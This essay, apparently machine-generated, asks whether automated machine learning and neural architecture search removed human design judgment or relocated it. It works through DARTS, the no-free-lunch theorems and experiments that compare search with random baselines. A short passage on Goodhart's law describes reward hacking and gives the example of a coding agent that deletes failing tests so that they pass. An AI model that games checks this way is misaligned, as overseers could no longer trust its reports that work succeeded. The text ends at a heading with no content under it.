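# Did automating machine learning design eliminate human judgment or relocate it?

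## What was automated and what counts as human judgment

Machine learning produces programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Someone still has to decide what kind of program will learn from the examples, how it will train and what will count as success. For most of the field's history, experts made these choices by intuition and trial and error. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that makes some of these choices by search, trying many models, settings or data-processing steps and keeping whatever scores best. Since about 2013, researchers have applied it to more and more design choices. They disagree about whether it replaced the experts' judgment or moved that judgment to new choices, such as which designs the software may try and how it scores them.

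### What a designer decides

If a hospital wants software to flag chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia, the designer first picks the features, which are the measurements that go into the model, such as raw pixels or hand-built summaries of edges and texture. The designer then picks the type of model. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, while a neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units and learns the strength, or "weight", of each connection.

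Every type of model has hyperparameters, which the designer sets before training starts. *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) gives as examples the number of neurons in a hidden layer and the number of data points a decision tree's leaf must hold before it can be split. A neural network also needs an architecture, which specifies how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. The training protocol covers how long to train, how to distort the training images for variety (data augmentation) and how to keep the network from fitting chance patterns in the data (regularization).

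People also choose the objective and the test data, which are easy to overlook as choices because they seem to come with the problem. A missed pneumonia is probably worse than a false alarm, and somebody has to decide how much worse. If all the test images come from one hospital's scanner, a good score is weak evidence that the model will work at another hospital.

How much of the job AutoML covers depends on how broadly it is defined. The tutorial by Feurer and Elsken (2019) lists cleaning the data, engineering features, selecting a model family, setting hyperparameters and combining models. *Automated Deep Learning*, by Dong, Kedziora and colleagues, uses a broader definition that extends from formulating the problem through deployment and maintenance.

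### How each choice became a target

Feature design was the first major expert task to be automated, though indirectly. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, learns features from raw data, so experts no longer had to design them. But as Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019) point out in *Neural Architecture Search*, this success increased demand for architecture engineering, which gave experts the new job of designing increasingly complex networks by hand.

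Researchers next automated the choice of model type and hyperparameters. Dong and colleagues date modern AutoML from the 2013 release of Auto-WEKA, a tool built on WEKA, an open-source machine learning package. Thornton and colleagues observed that users of such packages often chose an algorithm by reputation and left its settings at their defaults. Auto-WEKA treats the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter and searches 39 classification methods, their settings, and a range of ways to select features together. It builds a statistical model of how error depends on the settings, uses the model to pick a promising configuration, tests it, updates the model, and repeats until time runs out.

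Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated search for a neural network's structure. Elsken and colleagues trace it to a 1989 project that evolved architectures with a genetic algorithm. It became a mainstream topic after Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained 12,800 candidate networks to design one image classifier, running up to 800 at a time, each on its own graphics processor. Researchers soon automated other design choices. Dong and colleagues list two searches from 2018, one over the loss function of a reinforcement learning agent (the formula that its training minimizes) and one over data augmentation. In their 2022 chart of the field, they still label automated problem formulation an "unexplored area". Since then, researchers have begun to use AI agents that propose, run and analyze experiments on their own.

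### The parts of an architecture search

Elsken and colleagues split a NAS system into three parts. The *search space* is the set of candidate designs available to the search. The *search strategy* is the procedure for choosing which candidate to try next. *Performance estimation* measures how good a candidate is, most simply by training it and checking it on data not used in training. The search ranks candidates by the resulting score, the *fitness metric*, which is usually accuracy on that held-back "validation" data. To compare whole methods, researchers use a *benchmark*, a fixed dataset or task with a scoring rule. The most popular one in NAS is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

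White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write the task down as an optimization problem:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Under this definition, the program finds the weights $w^*(a)$ that give each architecture $a$ the lowest error on the training data, then chooses the architecture whose trained version has the lowest error on the validation data. In practice, people choose the search space $\mathcal{A}$, the dataset, the training pipeline and the computing budget, which the definition takes as given.

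Zoph and Le's system illustrates this division. A neural network called the controller designs another network layer by layer, choosing each layer's filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 or 7 and its number of filters from 24, 36, 48 or 64. The system trains the new network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and measures its accuracy on 5,000 held-back images. It then uses that accuracy as a reward to update the controller, which makes high-scoring designs more likely.

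The researchers made several choices around this loop. They set a schedule for depth, starting at 6 layers and adding 2 after every 1,600 samples. After the search, they tuned the winning network's learning rate and three other settings. For their best result, they also fixed the positions of two pooling layers (which shrink the image), reduced the choice of filter counts and, once the search was over, added 40 filters to every layer. Adding the filters lowered the test error from 4.47% to 3.65%. The closest comparable human design had an error of 3.74%, so the machine's design beat it only after this manual change. The comparison was reasonably fair, because widening a finished network is routine and the human design was also wide. But the result depended on the researchers' choices as well as the automated search.

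### The promise and the early doubt

Thornton and colleagues hoped to help non-experts get good results with "minimal human effort". Google made a bigger promise when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a project called AutoML on May 17, 2017. MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) presented the project as an answer to a shortage of experts. In Google's *Making AI work for everyone*, Pichai wrote that the company had shown it was possible "for neural nets to design neural nets". He hoped that within three to five years this would allow "hundreds of thousands of developers" to do what a few PhDs could do at the time. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, described a system that might train 15,000 or 20,000 models on a problem, much as a human expert tries things out. "This is essentially automated now," Dean said,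 according to FactorDaily's *If data is the new oil*. The broadest claim is in a survey, *Exploring the Intersection between Neural Architecture Search and Continual Learning* (2022), where the stated purpose of NAS is to "minimize or completely eliminate the limitations posed by the human factor".

These promises differ. Pichai's is about who can design a network, and it could come true even if the design still depended on choices a few experts had made earlier. Dean's is about the labor of trying things out on "a problem we care about", and software does not determine which problem that is. Only the survey's wording amounts to a claim that the human contribution itself might disappear.

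Researchers in the field doubted early on that machine learning design had been fully automated. Li and Talwalkar (2018), in *What is neural architecture search?*, wrote that specialized NAS methods are "not actually fully automated" because their search spaces start from architectures that people designed. Elsken and colleagues noted that using prior knowledge makes the search space smaller and the search easier, but also introduces human bias that may prevent the search from finding anything truly new. *AutoSpace* (2021) compares eight earlier methods and marks the design of the search space as manual in all of them. It proposes searching for a good search space within a larger one, but a person still has to define the larger one.

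*An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (Kyriakides and Margaritis, 2020) contains the clearest statement that human judgment was relocated. It concludes that NAS apparently does not remove the decision process of architectural design but "replaces it with another". It compares this to the move from machine code to assembly to high-level programming languages, in which programmers still made decisions, but at a higher level.

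The analogy is good, but it supports less than it seems to, because working at a higher level can eliminate some decisions while moving others. Programmers still make design decisions, but hardly any now decide which processor register holds which number. That choice once took real skill, and no equally important choice about registers replaced it. Kyriakides and Margaritis also offer their conclusion as an observation, without measuring how much the new decisions matter compared with the old.

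### Elimination, relocation and three measures

*Human judgment* means a person's choice that no given rule or score settles, such as what to try, what to measure, or when a result is good enough. When a machine takes over a design choice, judgment is *eliminated* if no human choice of comparable weight replaces it, and *relocated* if the result now depends on a different human choice, made earlier or later. Judgment can also be relocated and reduced at the same time. For example, an expert who used to tune every model by hand uses less judgment when she writes down sensible ranges once and lets a search choose within them.

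Everything hangs on "comparable weight", and there is more than one way to weigh a choice.

**Sensitivity** is how much the result varies with the human choice compared with the machine's. Suppose a person chooses $h$, perhaps a search space or a training protocol, the program then chooses an architecture $m$, and the outcome scores $s$. The variation in scores splits into two terms:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \operatorname{Var}_h\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid h]\big) + \mathbb{E}_h\big[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid h)\big]$$

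The first term is how far the average score moves when the person chooses differently. The second is how far the score moves when the program picks differently and the person's choice stays fixed. A large first term and a small second one suggest that judgment was relocated, while a first term near zero suggests that it was eliminated. Both terms depend on which alternatives the experiment includes. A narrow search space makes the second term small by construction, and a few absurd training protocols would inflate the first. The results therefore apply only to the range of options the experiment varied. Elsken and colleagues had already called it conceivable in 2019 that improvements in training ingredients affect published scores more than the architectures that NAS finds.

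**Expert time** is the number of hours experts spend on the remaining human choice. If a specialist used to spend weeks on a choice for each new problem, and one team now makes it once for thousands of users, the choice takes less expert time, even if results depend on it as much as ever.

**Responsibility** means answering for the outcome. When the pneumonia model fails at the second hospital, a person, not the search program, has to explain why the test images came only from the first. Experiments don't measure this, but it is often what people mean when they say that a human should decide.

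The three can disagree, as they do in one of the best-known architecture searches.

### A count of the choices in DARTS

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) introduced a method that cut the computing time for a search from thousands of processor-days to a few. The method searches for a *cell*, a small block that the finished network repeats many times. A cell has seven nodes. Two input nodes carry the outputs of the two previous cells, four intermediate nodes follow, and one output node joins the outputs of those four. Each intermediate node can take input from both input nodes and from every intermediate node before it, which makes 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 possible connections, or edges.

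Each edge can hold one of eight operations. Four are convolutions, filters that slide across the image, in two types and two sizes. Two are pooling operations, which summarize small neighborhoods by their maximum or average. The last two are the identity, which passes data on unchanged, and "zero", which means no connection. During the search, all eight run on every edge at once, and the program adjusts the proportions of the mix. It alternates between improving the network's weights on training data and improving the mixing proportions on validation data. The cells come in two kinds, a normal cell and a "reduction" cell that halves the image's height and width, so the program tunes 224 numbers that describe the architecture (14 edges × 8 operations × 2 kinds of cell).

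At the end each intermediate node keeps its two strongest incoming edges, each with its strongest operation other than zero. That leaves eight edges with seven possible operations apiece. (White and colleagues describe the cell as eight edges with eight choices each, which blends the finished cell with the menu used during the search.) The $k$-th intermediate node has $k+1$ possible sources and hence $(k+1)k/2$ possible pairs of them, so the number of finished cells is

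$$\prod_{k=1}^{4} \frac{(k+1)k}{2} \times 7^2 = 180 \times 7^8 \approx 10^9$$

With two kinds of cell, there are about $10^{18}$ possible architectures. The program's choice among them amounts to about sixty yes-or-no answers, and people decided the rest of the design.

| Choice | What Liu and colleagues had fixed |
|---|---|
| Operations | The menu of eight, and the order of steps inside each convolution |
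| Cell layout | Seven nodes, two inputs, two edges kept per intermediate node |
| Outer network | Reduction cells at one third and two thirds of the depth; 8 cells during the search, 20 in the final network |
| Training protocol | 50 epochs for the search and 600 for the final network, with three added techniques, among them cutout (blanking out part of each training image) |
| Data and metric | CIFAR-10, with half the training images set aside for validation; validation loss as the score |
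| Final pick | Four searches from different random starts, with the best cell chosen after a short retraining |

We cannot directly compare the sizes of the two columns, because the program's options are on a written list and nobody wrote down the layouts and protocols that Liu and colleagues might have used instead. A large number of options also does not mean that the choice among them strongly affects performance, since a billion billion networks could all perform about equally well.

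Human judgment in DARTS may have come to require little expert time while remaining important. Much of the setup follows earlier NAS papers. Liu and colleagues kept two edges per node so that their cells would be comparable with existing ones, and they used 8 cells in the search so that the network would fit on a single graphics processor. Such choices took them little time because others had already made them or the hardware forced them. It is less clear how much the results depend on these choices. White and colleagues call many such choices in cell-based spaces ad hoc, with unclear impact, and Liu and colleagues took the good results of random search as a sign of how much search space design matters.

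### When the score stops measuring the goal

People still choose the fitness metric, and the metric is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score usually matches the goal behind it in ordinary cases, but a strong search goes beyond those to cases where the two differ. A learning agent that raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure is *reward hacking*. For example, a coding agent asked to make failing tests pass might delete the tests.

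Architecture search has milder versions of this problem. To save computing time, many systems train each candidate only briefly, which favors networks that learn quickly over those that would perform best after full training. Elsken and colleagues cite results in which the ranking of candidates changes dramatically when the shortened training differs too much from full training. Liu and colleagues deliberately produced another case by letting their program tune the architecture and the weights together on the combined training and validation data. The cell it found did worse than one from random search, and they suspected that the architecture had overfitted the data. The standard version of DARTS guards against this by tuning the architecture only on images that the weights never train on, a rule the researchers set before the search began.

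## Theoretical arguments that some human input must remain

The rule that kept DARTS from overfitting was one of many things its designers had to supply before the program could run. There is a theoretical argument that every search, however good, depends on human input of this kind. Assembled from its usual parts, it runs as follows:

1. A search needs a set of candidates and a way to rank them.
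2. Averaged over all possible problems, no search does better than any other, so a search that works well owes its success to assumptions that fit the problem.
3. The ranking expresses what somebody wants, and a search cannot derive that from the candidates.
4. So a person has to supply the candidates, the assumptions and the ranking.

A search needs candidates and a ranking almost by definition, because a program with nothing to choose from, or no way to rank its options, isn't searching. The rest of the argument is open to dispute.

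### The no free lunch theorem

The claim about averages rests on a theorem that Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They take a finite set of candidates $X$ and a finite set of possible scores $Y$. A problem is any function $f$ that gives each candidate a score. A search algorithm $a$ looks at the candidates it has tried so far, with their scores, and picks one it has not tried. Write $d_m$ for the list of scores it has collected after $m$ tries. Then for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any list $d_m$,

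$$\sum_{f} P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_{f} P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over every possible problem. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores collected therefore has the same average for all algorithms, including one that picks at random. Running time is outside the theorem.

To see why, suppose there are only three networks (small, medium and large), each either good (1) or bad (0), which makes eight possible problems. A search may test two networks. The "steady" search always tests the small one and then the medium one. The "jumping" search also tests the small one first, then the medium one if the small one was good or the large one if it was bad.

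| Scores (small, medium, large) | Steady search finds a good network | Jumping search finds a good network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | yes | no |
| 0, 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, then anything (four problems) | yes | yes |

Each search succeeds on six of the eight problems. The jumping search adapts to what it finds, but this doesn't help, because when all eight problems count equally, learning that the small network is bad gives no information about the other two networks.

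If we now assume that networks of similar size tend to score alike, we can remove the two zigzag problems (0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1). The jumping search succeeds on five of the remaining six problems, and the steady search succeeds on four. Neither program has changed, so the jumping search is better only because its rule fits the new assumption.

### Where the assumptions can come from

Real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) points out that the average includes a great many "unnatural" functions that would never arise in practice. Igel and Toussaint make the objection precise in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They show that when the problems in a set are equally likely, all searches tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling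 the scores among the candidates always yields a problem in the set. The six problems left above fail this test, since they include 0, 0, 1 but not 0, 1, 0. Closed sets are rare. With two scores, 15 of the 255 possible sets of problems are closed when there are three candidates, and 2,047 of roughly $10^{308}$ are closed when there are ten.

So some searches are almost certainly better than others in practice, but that doesn't tell the designer which ones. A world where neighboring sizes usually score differently is as non-uniform as a smooth one, and the steady search wins there. Wolpert and Macready had already replied that the existence of structure doesn't justify any particular algorithm; the designer has to know the structure and build it in. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives a version of the theorem in which all searches tie again when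 averaged over every possible *distribution* of problems.

The search therefore needs information about the world, but a program could learn it from a record of past problems instead of getting it from a person. Wolpert finds that the same limit applies to this approach. His example is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method does best on held-back data. Averaged over all possible problems, it does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses whichever method does worst. Trusting a track record is therefore also an assumption, though Wolpert notes that nobody disputes it, and it can be seen as a formal version of the scientific method. It is an unusual kind of human input because results depend on it completely, yet it takes up no expert's time.

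Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that a learner needs little beyond one further assumption, that real data tend to be simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. The real datasets they tested compress well, whereas almost all random data are incompressible. In one experiment they took tables of data on subjects such as ad clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small image-recognition networks on the images. The networks did well even though the tables had no spatial structure, and a preference for simple patterns was enough to explain most of their performance. Language models with random weights also favored simple sequences, and models trained on text favored them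 more strongly. People had not collected that text to teach software to prefer simple sequences, so the software picked up at least one useful assumption from data that nobody had selected for that purpose.

Wolpert has answered earlier work along these lines by arguing that a preference for simplicity is just another assumption about which problems are likely. That is correct, but it is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' claim that this one assumption suits most of the problems people care about. It remains in dispute whether such a general assumption, made once for every problem, should count as significant human judgment, though it hardly does if judgment is measured in expert time.

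### Whether the regress ends in something small

Another program could search for the larger space that AutoSpace takes as given, a third could search for the space above that, and so on. Each step raises the same question, so the important issue is how large the last human input has to be.

For the set of candidates, it could be very small. Suppose a practitioner lists $N$ models and lets a program pick the one with the lowest error on $n$ held-back examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the winner's true error exceeds its measured error by no more than

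$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Goldblum and colleagues apply this formula to 100 million models and 20,000 examples, and put the gap at under 3.4 percentage points with 99% probability. (The formula gives 2.4, so their figure is conservative.) The limit depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so squaring that number, to $10^{16}$, raises the limit only from 2.4 to 3.2 points. They also note that code for a nearly state-of-the-art vision model fits in 280 characters. Anyone can define a search space that includes such code in a few words, as "every program of up to 280 characters". If each character has about 100 possible values, this space holds about $10^{560}$ programs, and about 65,000 held-back examples would suffice to choose among them with a gap below ten points.

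Nobody could run that search, since Zoph and Le's far smaller one already took hundreds of processors. This suggests that people who narrow a search space are mostly saving computation. Their choice matters a lot when computation is scarce and should matter less as it becomes more plentiful. The formula also depends on the assumption that future cases resemble the held-back examples. It doesn't protect a hospital whose scanners differ from the ones that produced the test images, so somebody still has to anticipate such differences.

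More computation doesn't help decide how networks should be ranked. Suppose that per thousand patients, network A misses 2 cases of pneumonia and raises 30 false alarms, while network B misses 6 and raises 10. If one missed case is as bad as $c$ false alarms, A is better when $2c + 30 < 6c + 10$, that is, when $c > 5$. X-rays contain no information about $c$. A program could estimate it from doctors' past decisions, but the estimate would then reflect the doctors' judgment, including their mistakes. In automated reward design, researchers have a program search for a better training score, but they need another score to tell whether it is better.

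The final input here might still be short. For example, "Minimize the number of wrong diagnoses" implicitly sets $c$ to 1. This instruction takes a moment to write, but finding out that it is the wrong one may take years of practice in a hospital. The relocation argument therefore succeeds for the ranking, as long as somebody wants something in particular from the search. For candidates and assumptions, it establishes only that some input remains, and that input could be general, easy to provide and made only once.

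### The case for elimination

If human knowledge mainly saves computation, it should lose value as computation gets cheaper. Sutton made this case in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay on 70 years of AI research. He argues that building researchers' knowledge into a system always helps in the short term, but progress then levels off and a general method that can use more computation overtakes the system. In chess, a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same pattern followed in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-built ones. Sutton concludes that people should build in "only the meta-methods" of search and learning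 and use those to find the rest.

Sutton's examples are good evidence about assumptions but poor evidence about goals, because in all four fields people had settled what counted as success before they applied the computation. The rules of chess define a win, and a transcript is correct if it matches the recording. Some human ideas about the subject also remained. Sutton grants that modern vision networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are assumptions about images, though far fewer than before. He also picked the cases to illustrate the lesson, and he gives no count of fields where extra computation failed to overtake expert knowledge.

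*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) goes further and proposes AI-generating algorithms, which would learn the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments all at once. Clune's best evidence that this can work is that Darwinian evolution, a very simple process, produced the human mind. Evolution is also the strongest counterexample to the last step of the relocation argument, because the laws of physics fixed what organisms were possible, survival and reproduction ranked them, and no person supplied either. But no one had set out to produce a mind, and evolution might never have produced one, so someone who wants a particular result in a reasonable time can't rely on a process like it.

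Clune acknowledges that people might still have to choose the "materials" of the networks, such as which types of artificial neuron to include. They would also need a reward for the program that generates environments, which Clune calls a "wide open question". Rewarding environments for producing intelligence won't work, partly because there is no agreed measure of it and partly because an early search would get no signal, just as an IQ test would not help anyone breed cleverer bacteria. Clune tentatively proposes rewarding an environment if agents trained elsewhere learn in it faster than untrained agents do, and if it is neither too easy nor too hard.

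POET, a system that Clune and colleagues built, shows how far this had progressed. It generates obstacle courses for simulated robots, alters them bit by bit, and discards those that are too easy or too hard for the current robots. The courses can vary in their hills, gaps and tree stumps, but they can never include a door or a game of chess, because people chose a simulator that cannot represent either.

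Clune says of general intelligence that "we will know it when we see it". Recognizing it is also a human judgment, made after the search instead of before it. Clune expects an AI-GA to need fewer human-made building blocks than the usual approach, and the process would no longer include I.Q. tests or hand-built curricula. So even the most ambitious version of the elimination case describes a large reduction in human judgment, with some remaining before and after the search.

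### When cheap prediction makes judgment more valuable

If the ranking is the input most likely to stay with people, its value may rise or fall as machines take over the rest. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) presents an economic model of this. A decision maker chooses an action $x$ without knowing the state of the world $\theta$. *Prediction* supplies information about $\theta$. *Judgment*, used in a narrower sense than usual, means working out the payoff $u(x, \theta)$ of each action in each state. When a bank decides whether to approve a card payment, prediction means estimating the chance of fraud, and judgment means working out how bad it is to turn away an honest customer.

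The basic model has two states. A safe action always yields $S$. A risky action yields either $R$ or $r$ in each state, with $R > S > r$, and only judgment can reveal which. Suppose $S = 6$, $R = 10$ and $r = 0$, the two states are equally likely, and the two risky payoffs are equally likely in each state. Without judgment, the risky action yields 5 on average in either state. The decision maker would therefore choose the safe action whatever the forecast, so even a perfect forecast of the state has no value.

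Judgment takes time, and the delay shrinks the eventual payoff to a fraction $q$ of its full value. With a forecast, the decision maker needs to judge only the state that will occur, for an expected payoff of $8q$. Without one, the choices are to skip judgment (6), to judge one state and then act ($6.75q$), or to go on to the other state if the risky action looks good in the first ($4q^2 + 3q$). Taking the best option in each case gives:

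| Quality of judgment, $q$ | Payoff without prediction | Payoff with prediction | Gain from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

At $q = 0.8$, judgment is worth the delay only once people know from a forecast where to apply it. From $q = 0.75$ to about 0.94, judgment and prediction are complements, because improving either one makes the other more valuable. Above that they become substitutes, since someone who can judge almost instantly can work out both states in advance and gains less from knowing which one is coming.

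Cheaper prediction raises the value of some kinds of judgment but not others. The slides for Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) distinguish spotting hidden opportunities in a risky action from spotting its hidden costs. People who can't predict the state of the world choose the safe action, so the judgment that helps them is noticing an opportunity they would otherwise miss. Good forecasts lead them to take the risky action more often, so noticing its hidden costs becomes more valuable. *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (2018), by the same economists, observes that prediction has little value if experience shows that one action is best in every state.

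When there are many possible states, the model also allows people to program their judgment into software. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that in common situations people learn the right action and program it in. In situations too rare or too hard to predict, a machine can apply a default. People handle the remaining cases, where a forecast exists but nobody has written down what to do. Better prediction increases the number of these cases, while programming the answers reduces it. They add that the extra human decisions may provide the material for automating such decisions later.

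Agrawal and colleagues' model assumes that people do the judging, so it can't show that they must. They justify the assumption by saying that there was "no current way" for an AI to infer what humans value, beyond rudimentary experiments, which was a statement about the technology of the time. The model does support the claim that while judgment stays with people, automating the work around it can make them judge more.

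### What automation leaves to the operator

In these theories, the remaining human input is a deliberate choice about goals or assumptions. In practice, people may just get whatever tasks are left over. Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* about process plants and aircraft, where designers often saw human operators as unreliable and tried to remove them. Bainbridge observed that such a designer still leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and they usually consist of watching the system and taking over when it fails.

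People are poorly suited to either task. Even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have only a beginner's skill when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over. Checking the machine's decisions is harder still. Bainbridge asks how a human can judge that the computer's answer is wrong if the company installed it because human judgment wasn't good enough. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies persisted.

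Only some of this carries over to machine learning design. A researcher who doubts the result of an architecture search has more time than a pilot in flight, and can spend a week retraining the winning network or testing it on new data. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. The loss of skill is a more serious worry. The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Engineers who have never tuned a network themselves could similarly lack the skill to judge whether a search has found a good design or exploited a flaw in the score. Expert time saved on the task may then have to go into training. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems, where people hardly ever need to step in, might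 require the most training.

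## Experiments that compare search with random choice

Theory can show that a search needs human input, but only experiments can measure how much a particular result depends on that input. In the usual experiment, researchers draw an architecture at random from the search space, train it with the same protocol as the design that the search chose, and compare the two. If the random design does nearly as well, the search contributed little, and the credit belongs to whoever built the space and the training protocol.

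Search and random choice can tie for two reasons. Almost all the designs in the space may be good, so it barely matters which one the program picks. Or the space may contain much better designs that the search missed, in which case a better program could later find them and outperform random choice.

### Random sampling and random search

In *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, Lindauer and Hutter (2019) distinguish two baselines. *Random sampling* draws one architecture and returns it untested, so its expected score is the average score of all architectures in the search space. *Random search* draws many architectures, evaluates each one and keeps the best.

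Random search is a form of automation, because a program tries the candidates and selects the one with the best score. It lacks only a sophisticated rule for deciding what to try next. If a more elaborate method ties with random search, its rule was unnecessary, but automated testing and selection may still have been useful. A tie with random sampling weakens the case for automation more, because a design picked at random, without comparing candidates, would have worked as well.

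Random search is also a stronger opponent than it sounds. Suppose we rank all the architectures in a space from best to worst, and let $t$ be a fraction of that ranking, so that $t = 0.01$ marks the top 1%. One random draw misses the top fraction $t$ with probability $1-t$, and $k$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-t)^k$. The expected position of the best draw is therefore

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^k \, dt = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

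which is roughly the top $100/k$ percent. A hundred draws should reach about the top 1%, however large the space is. This is a statement about rank, and in some spaces the top 1% is barely more accurate than the average. It also assumes that the program can tell which of its draws is best, which is expensive when every test means training a network.

### Eight methods on five datasets

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation is Frustratingly Hard*, made the broadest comparison with random sampling. They tested eight search methods, most of them relatives of DARTS, each of which could search on CIFAR-10 in less than four days with one graphics processor. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of object, and smaller collections of photographs of sports, indoor scenes and flowers. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times and drew eight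 random designs from the method's search space. They then trained all sixteen designs with the method's training protocol.

They scored each method by its relative improvement,

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

where $Acc_m$ is the average test accuracy of the designs that the method found and $Acc_r$ is the average for the random designs. Dividing by the random average removes most of the advantage that a method gets from a well-built space or a good training protocol.

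| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Sports | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 0.74 | −0.89 | −1.06 | −0.66 | −2.48 |
| PDARTS | 0.52 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| NAO | 0.44 | −0.01 | −2.05 | −1.53 | −0.13 |
| StacNAS | 0.43 | 2.87 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| DARTS | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| MANAS | 0.18 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 1.48 | 0.70 |
| ENAS | 0.01 | −3.44 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
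| NSGANET | −0.48 | 1.37 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 1.47 |

CNAS had the largest gain on CIFAR-10. Its RI of 0.74 corresponds to 0.69 percentage points, which implies that its random designs averaged about 93% accuracy (100 × 0.69 / 93 ≈ 0.74). On the other four datasets, CNAS did worse than random sampling. Of the table's 40 values, 13 are negative, and the average of all 40 is 0.14%. Only PDARTS beat random sampling on all five datasets.

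Seven of the eight methods beat random choice on CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues suspect this is because the methods' developers had tuned their settings on that dataset. None of the developers had reported how long the tuning took. If Yang and colleagues are right, some of the small gain over random choice in the table came from people adjusting the search. The table covers only fast methods, not searches on the scale of Zoph and Le's.

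### Training, depth and luck

Random designs from different methods' search spaces differed in accuracy by much more than any search improved on them. Yang and colleagues suspected that the training protocols were responsible. They drew eight random designs from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 with ten protocols. The simplest protocol ran for 600 epochs with no added techniques, while the most elaborate ran for 1,500 epochs, widened the network, and added several regularization and data augmentation techniques. Accuracy differed by more than 3 points between these two protocols, whereas the best search improved on random designs by 0.69 points. One random design trained with the most elaborate protocol reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time. The protocols had similar effects on ResNet-50, a hand-designed network.

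These 3 points don't all come from human skill. Longer training and wider networks mostly require more computing time. One of the added techniques, AutoAugment, is a set of image distortions that an earlier automated search had found, though people still had to decide to use it.

Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space with the standard protocol. Their accuracies averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The best of 214 random designs should be in about the top half percent of the space, yet it was only 0.53 percentage points more accurate than the average.

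Next, Yang and colleagues built a deliberately poor menu of operations. It replaced the more efficient convolutions in DARTS with plain ones, including wasteful 11 × 11 filters, and also offered the identity, "zero" and two kinds of pooling. The average of 56 random designs from this menu was only 0.18 points lower. They concluded that the success of the space very likely comes from the hand-designed layout of the cell. That is plausible, but they never tried a poor layout, so the experiment shows only that the choice of operations matters little.

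We can estimate the sensitivity measure roughly by assuming that a designer is equally likely to use the plainest or the fullest protocol, and that their results differ by 3 points. The protocol then contributes a variance of 1.5² = 2.25, while the choice among designs contributes 0.23² ≈ 0.05, so the human choice of protocol accounts for about 98% of the variation. This figure is high partly because the two protocols are extremes and partly because people had already excluded bad networks from the space. If the program could choose any network, including ones that hardly learn, its choice would presumably account for far more of the variation.

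Some of the variation in accuracy among designs is due to luck. Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs twice, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights. Accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39. If such changes follow a bell curve, luck accounts for about a quarter of the variance among the 214 designs. Kendall's tau between the rankings from the two runs was 0.48 (1 means identical orders, 0 unrelated ones), so about a quarter of all pairs of designs swapped places.

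Depth, which DARTS increases after the search, had a similar effect on the rankings. When Yang and colleagues ranked 32 designs at different depths, tau between the rankings was 0.54 and some designs shifted by up to 18 places. The number of cells, which people choose, also affected accuracy much more than the choice of cell did.

### Searches with unreliable scores

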